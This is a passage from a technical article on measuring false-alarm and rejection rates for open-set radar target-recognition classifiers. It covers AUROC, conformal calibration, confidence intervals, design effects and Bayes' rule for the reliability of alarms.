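lowest total of false-rejection rate and Pfa ≤ √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

For an AUROC of 0.952, the limit is 31%. With equal numbers of targets and confusers, and at most 7.8% of targets misnamed, overall accuracy would then be at least 80%. The reported accuracy is 74%, so either the test images were far from evenly split between targets and confusers, or the threshold and the AUROC came from different images. Either way, the same system would get a different overall accuracy on a different mix of vehicles.

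The two ways of combining the networks also show how a different threshold can be mistaken for a better method. The version with the additional network rejected about 10% more of the confusers, and Flynn and colleagues attribute most of its higher overall accuracy to those rejections. But both versions use the same rejection score by definition, and their AUROCs are almost identical. The extra rejections therefore probably come from a different threshold, which would also have rejected more mission targets.

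### What the common scores leave out

AUROC measures how well targets and unknowns could be separated, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. In another of Lee and Kim's tests, which replaced features with differences between features, AUROC was 0.970 but the system accepted 83% of the unknowns. AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two groups. It is 1 if every target scores above 0.51 and every unknown below 0.50, and it is also 1 if targets score above 0.9 and unknowns below 0.1. But with a threshold of 0.505, a small shift in the scores, perhaps from a change of terrain, could cause many errors in the first system. To show this sensitivity, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues plot both error rates against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. A weakness of their measure is that rescaling the scores changes it even when every decision stays the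 same.

A common alternative to AUROC is the false-alarm rate at 95% target acceptance, usually called FPR95. It measures performance at one realistic operating point, but the threshold is usually set on the test targets themselves, so the score does not show whether a threshold set earlier would still accept 95% of them. The name is also ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) treats unknowns as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the false-rejection rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unknowns. For example, if scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for tanks (the targets) and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for trucks (the unknowns), FPR95 is 25% by the first definition and 61% by the second.

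The F1 score combines precision and recall, and ignores correctly rejected confusers. Treating all targets as one class and assuming that every accepted target gets the right name,

F1 = 2 × accepted targets / (2 × accepted targets + accepted confusers + rejected targets).

In a test with 1,000 targets and 200 confusers, a system that rejects every confuser but also 182 targets has an F1 of 0.90 and a Pfa of 0%. A system that accepts every confuser and rejects 18 targets has the same F1, but its Pfa is 100%. With 2,000 confusers, the first system's F1 would stay at 0.90, while the second's would drop to 0.49.

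According to *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), Scherreik and Rigling turned to Youden's index because F1 ignores correct rejections. *OpenAUC* (2022) shows that a system can accept every unknown and still match another system's score, both on open-set F1 and on Youden's index calculated class by class. The simple difference Pd − Pfa avoids this flaw because it can't exceed zero when Pfa is 100%.

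Some papers plot accuracy or F1 against openness, which increases as unknown types are added. These curves usually fall, but they can do so without the classifier getting worse. Suppose a system correctly handles 95% of known chips and 70% of unknown chips, and each type has the same number of chips. Overall accuracy is 91.9% with seven known types and one unknown type, and 87.5% with seven known and three unknown. Openness also depends only on the number of types, so it stays at 0.18 after Lee and Kim's swap, even though AUROC falls from 0.910 to 0.449.

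The open-set classification rate curve is the most informative of the common displays. Each point shows, for one threshold, the Pfa and the share of known targets that the system accepts and names correctly. Dhamija and colleagues' percentages at a Pfa of 1% are points on such curves. Misnamed targets lower this curve but not an ordinary ROC curve, though it doesn't separate them from rejected targets. A single curve for all confusers can also hide differences between them, such as the gap between the HMMWV and the M35 in the SAIP test. Drawing one curve per confuser type, and marking on each the threshold chosen before the test, would show the trade-off and the result a user would get.

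### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold from known targets with a guaranteed limit on false rejections. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the rule. The developer sorts the scores of N calibration targets, with high scores meaning unusual, and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

and ε is the false-rejection rate that the user will tolerate.

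Suppose nine tanks, none of them used in training, have distances of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.5 from the tank class, and the user tolerates 20% false rejections. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest distance, 2.7. If a tenth tank comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The system rejects it only if its distance is one of the two largest, which happens with probability 20%. This argument requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network. For a 5% limit, k would be 10, but there are only nine distances, so the only safe choice is to accept everything unless the user can collect at least 19 calibration tanks.

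The 20% is an average over possible calibration sets. Novello and colleagues explain that the false-rejection rate for any one set follows a beta distribution. With nine tanks, about one set in five gives a threshold that rejects more than 30% of future tanks. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation, and a stricter rule can hold the rate below the limit with, say, 90% confidence.

The guarantee also fails if future targets differ from the calibration targets. In the SAIP test at 0.3 m, the classifier rejected 1.3% of the images of five known vehicles but 15% of the images of the T72 with fuel drums. Calibrating a threshold on the first five would not have revealed this problem. Hundreds of images of one tank can support a guarantee about further images of that tank, but not about other tanks of the same type.

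None of this limits false alarms, because the threshold of 2.7 comes from tanks alone. If every delivery van has a distance above 5, Pfa on vans is 0%. If an unlisted tank always has a distance between 1 and 2, Pfa on it is 100%. The calibration data and the 20% guarantee are the same in both cases. Some papers use terms that obscure this. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) guarantees a "false-alarm rate", but uses the term for the rate at which known inputs are wrongly flagged as unknown, which is the false-rejection rate.

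Conformal methods can also produce a set of possible names instead of a yes-or-no decision. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version in which the score is 1 minus the softmax output for the true class. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.6, the set contains every name with a softmax output of at least 0.4. The ambiguous chip from earlier, with logits of 5.0, 4.9 and −3, gets both "tank" and "personnel carrier". The delivery van, with a softmax output of 0.997 for "tank", gets only that name, which looks like a confident identification.

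Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, produce prediction sets for radar images using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. In the abstract, they promise sets that "include the true target at a user-defined error rate". That promise does not apply to a vehicle of an unseen type, because its true label is not among those the set can include. The abstract addresses open-set problems but gives no limit on false alarms from unseen types. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) also notes that existing conformal methods assume a finite, known list of labels.

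The remaining error can be large. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applied conformal sets to an astronomy classifier that identifies short-lived events, such as exploding stars, from their light spectra. With a 10% error limit, 89% of spectra from known classes got a single label, but so did 77.5% of spectra from unknown classes. Raising the limit to 20% gave 40% of the unknown spectra an empty set, which a system can treat as a rejection, but it also weakened the guarantee for known classes.

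The ranking argument could in principle limit false alarms too, if developers applied it to confuser types. Suppose a developer draws nine types at random from all the types the system will meet, takes the same number of images of each, and sets the threshold so that the system rejects every image. A tenth type drawn in the same way has at most a 1 in 10 chance of containing the most target-like image, so the system has at least a 90% chance of rejecting all its images. With only two confuser types, such as the D7 and the ZIL131, that minimum drops to two in three. Both figures assume a random draw, but the confusers in public data sets are whatever vehicles the collectors could get.

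## How precisely a test measures the false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate measured on a few hundred chips is an estimate, and a different few hundred would have given a different rate. Yet Kerekes (2008) observed in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions* that researchers testing target detection on radar and similar imagery nearly always gave Pd and Pfa as precise values. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. Its width depends on what the tester counts as one independent observation, and for vehicle images this matters far more than the choice of formula.

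### If every chip were independent

Suppose a classifier rejects all 274 chips of the D7 bulldozer at a depression angle of 15°. The measured Pfa is 0%, but a classifier with a small true Pfa could get the same result by luck. If the chips are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)²⁷⁴. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

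p = 1 − 0.05^(1/274) ≈ 1.1%.

For other sample sizes, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper limit on Pfa when there are no false alarms. The exact formula also gives the number of chips a test needs. To show with 95% confidence that Pfa is below 10%, a classifier must reject 29 independent chips in a row. The number rises to 59 for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One false alarm raises the requirement for 1% from 299 to 473. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues review this kind of pass-or-fail calculation for detector standards, which often specify both a required false-alarm probability and a confidence level.

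Small tests give loose upper limits on the false-alarm rate, even under this generous assumption. AdaptSAPS comes with ten ready-made test runs of 120 images each, and at most 30% of the images in a run, or about 36, show confusers. Rejecting all 36 would give an upper limit of 8%. AdaptSAPS also scores each quarter of a run separately. A quarter has about nine confusers, and rejecting all nine would give a limit of 28%.

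Several formulas for such confidence intervals give slightly different results. Ross (2001), in *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics*, found that intervals from the two conventional methods could miss the true value up to 50% more or less often than intended, which corresponds to an error of only 10 to 15% in the interval's width. Treating similar images as independent can cause a much larger error.

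### Many views of one vehicle

The 274 chips all show the same bulldozer, at headings spaced an average of 1.3° apart. If the classifier rejects it at one heading, it will probably reject it at the next, so the second chip adds less information than a chip of a different vehicle would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Suppose a test has n chips in groups of m, with one vehicle per group, and let r be the correlation between the decisions on two chips from the same group. Each decision is 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected", with variance p(1 − p). The number of acceptances in a group then has the variance

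m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) r p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It shows how much larger the variance is than for independent chips, so n correlated chips are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For 274 chips of a single vehicle, n and m are both 274. With r = 0.1, the chips are worth 274 / 28.3, or about 9.7 independent ones. The table shows what this does to the upper limit when the classifier rejects every chip. The limits are approximate, because the formula for independent chips was not designed for fractional sample sizes.

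| Correlation r | Equivalent number of independent chips | 95% upper limit on Pfa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 73 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

More views of the same vehicle hardly help, because all the views together count as at most 1/r independent chips. At a correlation of 0.1, adding the 299 chips of the same bulldozer at 17° would raise the equivalent number of independent chips from 9.7 to 9.8.

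These limits apply to the wider group of vehicles that the bulldozer represents. Few users will encounter this particular bulldozer, but for a claim about it alone, on the same ground and at the same depression angle, the 274 chips cover nearly all of its headings. An upper limit of 1.1% is then probably cautious, because neighbouring views are similar and the headings between them are unlikely to give different results.

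The correlation also depends on what causes the errors. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, separates two sources of change in a vehicle's radar image. Speckle, the grainy pattern that forms when echoes interfere, changes significantly within a few degrees, while the vehicle's projected shape barely changes. If speckle causes the false alarms, they should be scattered fairly randomly over the headings. If the confuser has the same outline as a target, the classifier will probably accept it over a wide range of headings. A tester can tell the two cases apart by plotting the decisions against heading. If the classifier rejects every chip, however, the tester can't estimate r from the decisions and has to take a value from other vehicles.

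### Vehicle types as the sample

For SAIP's two confusers at 0.3 m resolution, treating the images as independent gives 95% intervals of 18 to 29% for the HMMWV (57 of 244 accepted) and 0.4 to 4.0% for the M35 (4 of 255). The intervals are far apart, so the difference between the two vehicles is much too large to attribute to random sampling of independent images.

The usual formula gives an interval of about 9 to 15% for the pooled rate of 12.2%, and neither vehicle's own rate falls within it. The interval would be right for another 499 images of the same two vehicles in the same proportions, but readers could easily mistake it for a range for confusers in general.

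A claim about confusers in general needs an interval that treats each type as one observation. The sample then consists of two numbers, 23.4% and 1.6%. Their average is 12.5% and their standard deviation is 15.4 percentage points, so the standard error of the average is 15.4 / √2, or 10.9 points. For a sample of two, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 12.7, and the 95% interval is

12.5% ± 138 percentage points.

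This range includes every possible false-alarm rate, so by this calculation the results for the two types put no limit on the average rate for other types.

The same two rates give a rough value for r. When the chips of each type form one group, r equals the variance of the true rates between types divided by p(1 − p). Here r is about 0.154² / (0.125 × 0.875), or roughly 0.2. At that correlation, the 499 confuser images measure the false-alarm rate about as precisely as ten independent images would. An estimate of r from two vehicles is very uncertain, but it suggests that the lower rows of the table above are more realistic than the top one.

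If the HMMWV, the M35 and a third type are all random draws from the same population, the ranking argument used in conformal calibration gives the third a 1 in 3 chance of doing worse than the HMMWV and the same chance of doing better than the M35. With k types in the test, the chance that the next one does worse than all of them is 1/(k + 1).

To estimate how many vehicle types a useful test needs, suppose the true false-alarm rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across types, the tester picks the types at random, and there are enough image chips of each type to measure its rate well.

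| Types tested | 95% interval for the average Pfa | Chance that the next type is worse than all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 135 points | 33% |
| 3 | ± 37 points | 25% |
| 5 | ± 19 points | 17% |
| 10 | ± 11 points | 9% |
| 20 | ± 7 points | 5% |
| 40 | ± 5 points | 2% |

Testing about ten vehicle types would be enough to tell whether the average false-alarm rate is nearer 10% or 30%, and testing about 40 would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. These numbers depend heavily on how much we assume the rate varies between types. With half the assumed spread, 12 types would give an interval of ±5 points, and with twice the spread it would take about 140. The t intervals are also crude for small samples, because false-alarm rates can't go below zero and probably cluster near it.

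Even if the average is known exactly, the rate for one vehicle type can be far from it. Suppose the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of 12.5% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Half of all types would have a Pfa below 7%, but one in twenty would have a Pfa above 45%. A tester should therefore report the rate for each type and the worst rate, as well as the average.

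Testers can also avoid modelling the rates by treating each type as a single pass-or-fail trial. Suppose a type fails if its Pfa exceeds 5%, and both the D7 and the ZIL131 pass. The formula for zero failures gives 1 − 0.05^(1/2), so we can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 78% of types would fail. The 548 chips tested at 15° don't lower this limit, because it depends only on the number of types tested and how many fail. If ten types all passed, the limit would be 26%, and if 29 did, it would be 10%.

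### More types or more views

Recording the same object again is usually cheaper than finding a new one. *Experiment design for measuring the probability of detection in remote sensing* (Torrione, Collins and Morton, 2014) studies the choice between the two for buried-threat detectors, where an extra pass over one buried object may cost less than burying another. It derives a formula for the relative value of the two options, so that a tester can meet a stated goal at the lowest cost.

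The design effect gives a feel for the difference. With r = 0.2 and about 270 chips, a tester could choose among these designs:

| Design | Chips | Equivalent number of independent chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 type, 274 views | 274 | 5 |
| 5 types, 55 views each | 275 | 23 |
| 27 types, 10 views each | 270 | 96 |

Standard survey theory also gives the best number of views per type for a fixed budget. If adding a type costs c times as much as adding a view, the best number is

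√(c × (1 − r) / r).

With r = 0.2 and c = 100, this comes to 20 views. A radar that circles the site records hundreds of views at almost no extra cost, so testers have no reason to discard any, but they should spend any extra money on more vehicles. They also need to spread the views around the vehicle, since 20 views of its front would not test the classifier on its side.

Individual vehicles of the same type also vary. One cargo truck may have a canvas cover while another has an open bed, and the classifier may accept only one of them. A test with a single example of each type, such as the SAIP test, cannot separate differences between types from differences within a type. If the concern is one common truck, testing several examples of that truck is more useful than testing several other types.

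### False alarms from clutter

Clutter has no fixed number of trials, so testers count false alarms per square kilometre instead. If they occur independently at a constant average density, the count follows a Poisson distribution. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits for x observed events:

lower limit = half the 2.5% point of a chi-square distribution with 2x degrees of freedom

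upper limit = half the 97.5% point of a chi-square distribution with 2(x + 1) degrees of freedom.

For three events, the 95% confidence limits on the true average are 0.62 and 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, a test would produce three or more events only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, a test would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

Novak and colleagues counted false alarms after each stage of the SAIP system in about 30 km² of clutter. Dividing the limits by the area gives these intervals:

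| Output of | False alarms | Density per km² | 95% interval per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 905 | 30 | 28 to 32 |
| Discriminator | 30 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Classifier | 3 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.29 |

A better system produces fewer false alarms to count, so the measured density is less precise. The final figure of 0.1 per km² is compatible with anything from one false alarm in 50 km² to one in 3.4 km².

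This also affects the comparison with the 1993 system, which produced one or two false alarms in 5 km². Suppose it produced two. If both systems had the same true density of false alarms, at least two of the five false alarms in the two tests would fall in the smaller area about 15% of the time. The counts therefore don't establish that the later system had a lower density of false alarms, though it may well have.

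Simonson's *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* describes how to choose the size of a clutter area before a test. If a system produces no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm density is 3 divided by the area, so showing that the density is below 0.1 per km² requires 30 km². Measuring a true density of 0.1 per km² to within about 30% either way requires roughly 43 false alarms, which would take about 430 km² to collect.

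These limits assume that false alarms occur independently, but clutter tends to come in groups. A farm may have three identical sheds, and a classifier that accepts one will probably accept them all. If SAIP's three false alarms had come from one such farm, they would count as one independent event, not three. With three false alarms in every group, the interval would widen to 0.003–0.56 per km².

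Clutter chips need the same correction as vehicle chips. Wise and colleagues extracted 1,160 of them from 100 scenes, or about 12 per scene. With a correlation of 0.1 within scenes, they carry about as much information as 560 independent chips. The reduction is much smaller than for the bulldozer because there are 100 groups instead of one. But all the scenes come from the Huntsville collection, so none of these intervals accounts for differences between northern Alabama and other landscapes.

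The SAIP density also leaves out confuser vehicles. Their effect can be estimated from the separate trial where the same final-stage classifier accepted 57% of HMMWV images and 6% of M35 images. The classifier's threshold was probably about the same as in the clutter test, because its 89% acceptance rate for known targets, multiplied by the preceding discriminator's 90% pass rate, gives the 80% reported for the whole system. If three HMMWVs had stood in the 30 km² of clutter and reached the classifier, they would have added 1.7 false alarms on average to the three from clutter. The Poisson interval covers only random variation in the count, so it does not account for vehicles missing from the scene.

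### Unknowns that no one has listed

No test can provide a useful limit on false alarms that holds for every conceivable unknown object, though buyers sometimes want one. Any working classifier accepts some images as targets, and one can always imagine an unknown object whose images would all be among those it accepts. Pfa on that object would be 100%, so no limit below 100% can hold for every unknown.

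In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved a related result about open-set recognition by an algorithm trained only on images of known classes. A situation here means one distribution of known images paired with one distribution of unknown images. The task is *learnable* over a collection of situations if some algorithm, given enough training images, comes as close as desired to the best available rule, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

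Their first impossibility theorem covers the collection of all possible situations, including those in which known and unknown images overlap. Suppose 20% of T72 chips look exactly like 20% of T62 chips, the T62 is the unknown, and all other chips are easy to tell apart. A rule that accepts the shared images has a Pfa of 20% and no false rejections, while a rule that rejects them has no false alarms and a false-rejection rate of 20%. If a fraction α of the objects in use are T62s, the total error rates are

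accept the shared images: 0.2 × α

reject the shared images: 0.2 × (1 − α).

Accepting is better when T62s are in the minority, and rejecting when they are in the majority. The training images show only T72s, so the algorithm can't learn α or which images the two tanks share from them. Any rule it learns from them will be far from the best one in some situations.

The second theorem applies even when known and unknown images never overlap, which makes it more surprising. A finite set of T72 chips leaves gaps between them, and the training data can't show whether a gap belongs to the T72 or to some other vehicle. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is impossible in this case for families of rules with limited complexity, if there is no limit to how many different images a rule can accept. Neural networks normally have limited complexity in this sense. For ordinary fully connected networks,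 the task is learnable in the non-overlapping case exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because the number of possible 128 × 128 pixel chips with 256 brightness levels has 39,457 digits.

A better score would not get around the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. It concludes that no single method will work everywhere and different settings need different algorithms.

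These theorems describe the worst case over a very broad collection of situations, and narrower collections can be learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result for the case where known and unknown images are only required not to overlap. They show that learning can be impossible even if the number of training images may vary with the situation. But they also show that the task becomes learnable if every unknown image lies more than a fixed distance from all the known ones, or if the two groups don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly.

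With a fixed distance, their method accepts exactly the images within that distance of a training image, because under the assumption no unknown object could have produced them. If the assumption holds, this rule never raises a false alarm, and its false rejections become rarer as training images fill the gaps. The SAIP classifier, with its limit on the match error, worked in much the same way, and its false alarms on the HMMWV show what happens when the assumption fails. Target images alone can't establish how far away the confusers are, so someone has to measure confusers too.

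The theorems limit what an algorithm can learn from target images, but they don't prevent anyone from measuring the finished classifier. If a tester defines a population of vehicles and draws types from it at random, the intervals above apply to that population, however the developer built the classifier and whether or not known and unknown images overlap. With 29 randomly drawn types and no failures, for example, a tester could write:

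"With 95% confidence, at most 10% of the truck models on this country's vehicle register have a Pfa above 5%, for this radar at a depression angle of 15° on open grassland."

Each part of that sentence limits the claim, which doesn't cover tractors, trucks in a city, or decoys. Dudgeon likewise notes that a large test set may give little insight into how a system performs in situations the set doesn't represent. A random draw is also hard to achieve, but if testers first draw a list from the register and then record which models they couldn't obtain, readers can at least judge whether the missing models are likely to be harder.

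## From the test rate to false alarms in use

When a classifier accepts an object as a target, the user wants to know how likely the alarm is to be wrong, which is the share of accepted objects that are non-targets. Pfa is the share of non-targets that the classifier accepts. The share the user needs depends on Pfa, but also on how many non-targets the classifier processes for each target.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

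Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accepted object is a target:

P(target | accepted) = Pd × P(target) / [Pd × P(target) + Pfa × P(non-target)].

Dividing the top and bottom by P(target) gives a simpler form, where r is the number of non-targets per target:

P(target | accepted) = Pd / (Pd + r × Pfa).

The table uses a Pd of 0.65 and a Pfa of 0.10, the rates that Zelnio and colleagues reported for out-of-library confusers. Each row assumes 100 targets.

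| Confusers per target | Targets accepted | Confusers accepted | Accepted objects that are targets | Rejected objects that are confusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 10 | 87% | 72% |
| 10 | 65 | 100 | 39% | 96% |
| 100 | 65 | 1,000 | 6% | 99.6% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but in the last one about 15 of every 16 alarms are wrong. As confusers become more common, a larger share of its rejections are correct, although it still misses 35 of the 100 targets. If a test shows only that Pfa is between 5% and 20%, the share of correct alarms at ten confusers per target could be anywhere from 25% to 57%.

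Accepting an object as a target multiplies the odds that it is one by Pd / Pfa, which is 6.5 here. With a hundred confusers per target, the odds rise from 1:100 to 6.5:100. For half the alarms to be correct, Pd would have to be a hundred times Pfa.

For this calculation, r should count only objects that reach the classifier. If an earlier stage removes most trees and bushes, they no longer matter much. For a complete system, false-alarm density is often easier to use. The full SAIP system kept 80% of targets and produced about 0.1 false alarms per km² of clutter. With one target in every 10 km², it would average 0.8 correct alarms and one false alarm per 10 km², so 44% of alarms would be correct. With one target in every 100 km², the share would be 7%, before counting any confuser vehicles.

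### Stated confidence

Some classifiers attach a probability to each alarm, but that probability is correct only for a particular mix of objects. Bray and Erteza write in their Sandia slides: "Cannot calculate confidence correctly unless know target to confuser ratio". The slide is about an older system that Sandia calls obsolete, but the limitation follows from Bayes' rule and applies to any classifier.

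A match score doesn't have this problem, since it only measures how well a chip fits a model. The ratio becomes necessary when someone converts the score into a probability. If the ratio in use differs from the one behind the stated probability, the user can correct the odds:

odds in use = stated odds × (targets per non-target in use) / (targets per non-target assumed).

Suppose a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of targets and confusers gives a confidence of 0.9 that an object is a target, which is odds of 9 to 1. If there are ten confusers per target in use, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. With a hundred confusers per target, the probability falls to 8%. This correction assumes that the targets and the confusers each look the same as they did in calibration. If a different kind of confuser appears, adjusting for the ratio is not enough.

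### How AdaptSAPS varies the mix

AdaptSAPS, the Air Force test package for adaptive classifiers, is one of the few public tests that deliberately change the proportion of targets. Wise and colleagues call each test run a mission and give it its own mix of targets and non-targets. The last column below is calculated for a classifier with a Pd of 0.65 and a Pfa of 0.10 on every kind of non-target.

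| Mission | Targets | Confusers | Clutter | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-rich | 60% | 10% | 30% | 91% |
| Baseline | 40% | 10% | 50% | 81% |
| Target-poor | 30% | 10% | 60% | 74% |
| Confusers | 40% | 30% | 30% | 81% |

The first three missions use the same kinds of target, confuser and clutter, so comparing them isolates the effect of changing their proportions. The recommended training data contain 72 target chips and 72 clutter chips, a ratio that matches none of the ten missions. A classifier that assumes the training ratio will therefore output the wrong probabilities.

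The system under test is told when a new mission begins but not what the mix is. After each decision, AdaptSAPS reveals whether the chip showed a target, so the system can estimate the mix as it goes. This feedback simulates later checks of the imagery by human analysts. Wise and colleagues assume the analysts never make mistakes, but acknowledge that a more realistic version would add errors. Feedback in use may also be less complete. If analysts check only the objects the system accepted, it gets no feedback on the targets it rejected.

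The package scores both separation and honesty about confidence:

score = (E + 1 − D) / 2,

where D is AUROC and a lower score is better. To find E, the package sorts the images by stated probability and divides them into five equal groups. In each group it compares the average stated probability with the actual fraction of targets, and E is the root-mean-square difference.

It is better to report E and D separately, because combining them into one score can hide what is wrong with a system. In a large mission with 40% targets, a system that reports 0.4 for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't separate targets from non-targets. Its E is about 0 and its D is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.25. A second system reports 0.9 for every target and 0.6 for every non-target. It separates them perfectly, but its E is 0.47, so its score is 0.23. The scores are almost the same, even though a simple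 correction would make the second system perfect and no correction would let the first separate targets from non-targets.

Small samples also inflate E, as Wise and colleagues warn. A quarter of a standard mission has 30 images, or six per group. If the true probability in a group is 0.5, chance alone moves the observed fraction of targets by about 0.2.

The bigger limitation is that the mixes are all fairly even. The target-poor mission has only 2.3 non-targets per target, and no ready-made mission has more than 0.75 confusers per target. Good calibration on these missions is weak evidence of good calibration in a search where only one object in a hundred is a target. Users can define their own missions with other proportions and thousands of images, which would allow a much harder test.

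### Decision risk with an assumed share of unknowns

Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, build the share of unknowns directly into the probability that a decision is wrong. Their model starts with a fraction β of unknown objects and calculates P₀, the probability that a particular object is unknown. The risk then depends on what the system decided:

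- if it accepted the object, the risk is P₀ plus the probability that the object belongs to a different known class
- if it rejected the object, the risk is 1 − P₀.

This is useful because a higher P₀ makes an acceptance less likely to be correct and a rejection more likely to be. But Erlygin and colleagues set β at 0.5 in every experiment, which assumes equal numbers of known and unknown objects. Suppose an accepted object has a P₀ of 0.1 under that setting. If there are really ten unknown objects for every known one, the odds that it is unknown are ten times as high, and P₀ becomes 0.53.

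Erlygin and colleagues say that earlier work found the model robust to β. The ranking can be robust even if the probabilities are not. Changing β multiplies the odds of "unknown" by the same factor for every object, so it leaves the order of P₀ unchanged. The ranking may be enough for choosing which alarms to review first, but the user can't work out from it how many of them are wrong.

Their tests on faces, whales, voices and text also show that the mix of errors can distort a ranking. The method weights the different risks, and the researchers chose the weights that best ranked errors on a validation set. In one text collection, nearly all the errors were false rejections. With the chosen weights, the method detected these well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for false acceptances was 0.20, much worse than chance. A developer who tunes such a method on data with few accepted confusers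 could get the same result.

Even after calibration, the stated error probabilities were off by an average of 2 percentage points on one face collection and 42 points on one of the text collections. The model also treats unknown objects as equally likely to fall anywhere in feature space. An unlisted tank is far more likely to fall near a known tank, so the model would probably underestimate the risk of accepting it.

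### Known targets under new conditions

So far Pd and Pfa have stayed fixed while the mix changed. A new viewing angle or sensor can change both rates, because a rule that rejects unfamiliar images may reject a known type of tank if the new view makes it look different.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this with simulated and measured radar images of ten MSTAR vehicle types. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated images with heavy random noise added, which helped the network recognize measured images. To find outliers, they calculated the distance from each image's features to the nearest reference image, and set the threshold to flag about 1% of the noisy simulated images. The ranges below cover the four networks they examined in detail.

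| Test images, all of known types | Flagged as outliers | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured images at 13.5–17.5° | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured images at about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

Every image in the table shows a vehicle type that the networks were trained on, so if a system had rejected objects flagged as outliers, every rejection would have been false. The share of images flagged, set at 1% on simulated images, rose to between 16% and 32% on measured ones, and to more than 80% at the steeper angle.

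Many of these rejections would have been unnecessary. The network that was best at naming vehicles at 30° flagged 109 of the 114 images, yet it named 87 of those 109 correctly. Rejecting every flagged image would have reduced Pd to 4%, even though the network could still name most of the vehicles. On measured images at the lower angles, all four networks named the unflagged images more accurately than the flagged ones, so the flag does carry some information. But Rainey and colleagues conclude that it is not a good indicator of whether the classifier still works.

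The 30° result comes from only two vehicle types. The researchers had used some of the measured images at lower angles to choose the amount of noise, so those images were not an independent test either. The experiment also included no unlisted vehicles. The networks flagged every photograph of a small object and every image of random noise, but this doesn't show what Pfa would be on trucks.

The reliability of an alarm depends on the ratio Pd / Pfa. If both rates fall, the user may see fewer alarms and think the system has improved, even if the remaining alarms are no more reliable. If known vehicles at a new angle score much like unlisted ones, as in Inkawhich's test at 30°, the ratio is close to 1 and an acceptance is almost no evidence that the vehicle is a listed one.

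### New places, different confusers

Moving to a new area can change the confusers even if the classifier treats each type exactly as before. With several kinds of non-target, the formula becomes

P(target | accepted) = Pd / (Pd + r₁ × Pfa₁ + r₂ × Pfa₂ + …),

where each kind has its own number per target and its own Pfa. At 0.3 m resolution, the SAIP classifier had a Pd of 96.4%, and it accepted 23.4% of HMMWV images and 1.6% of M35 truck images. Consider two places with ten confusers per target:

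| Confusers per target | Overall Pfa | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 M35s and 1 HMMWV | 3.8% | 72% |
| 1 M35 and 9 HMMWVs | 21% | 31% |

The target-to-confuser ratio is the same in both places, so it would not be enough to predict the share of correct alarms. The kind of background object also matters. The baseline and "hard clutter" missions in AdaptSAPS have identical proportions, but the baseline mission uses fences, tree lines and large roofs as clutter, while the "hard clutter" mission uses small buildings and vehicles.

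Users will seldom know these numbers exactly, but they can do the calculation for a quiet road, a busy one and a military depot to see whether the system would be useful in each. This requires a separate Pfa for each type of confuser, because an average from the test set can't be reweighted for a new place.

### What human reviewers can remove

A common remedy for false alarms is to have a person check each alarm. In theory, this works well if the person is accurate and makes different mistakes from the classifier.

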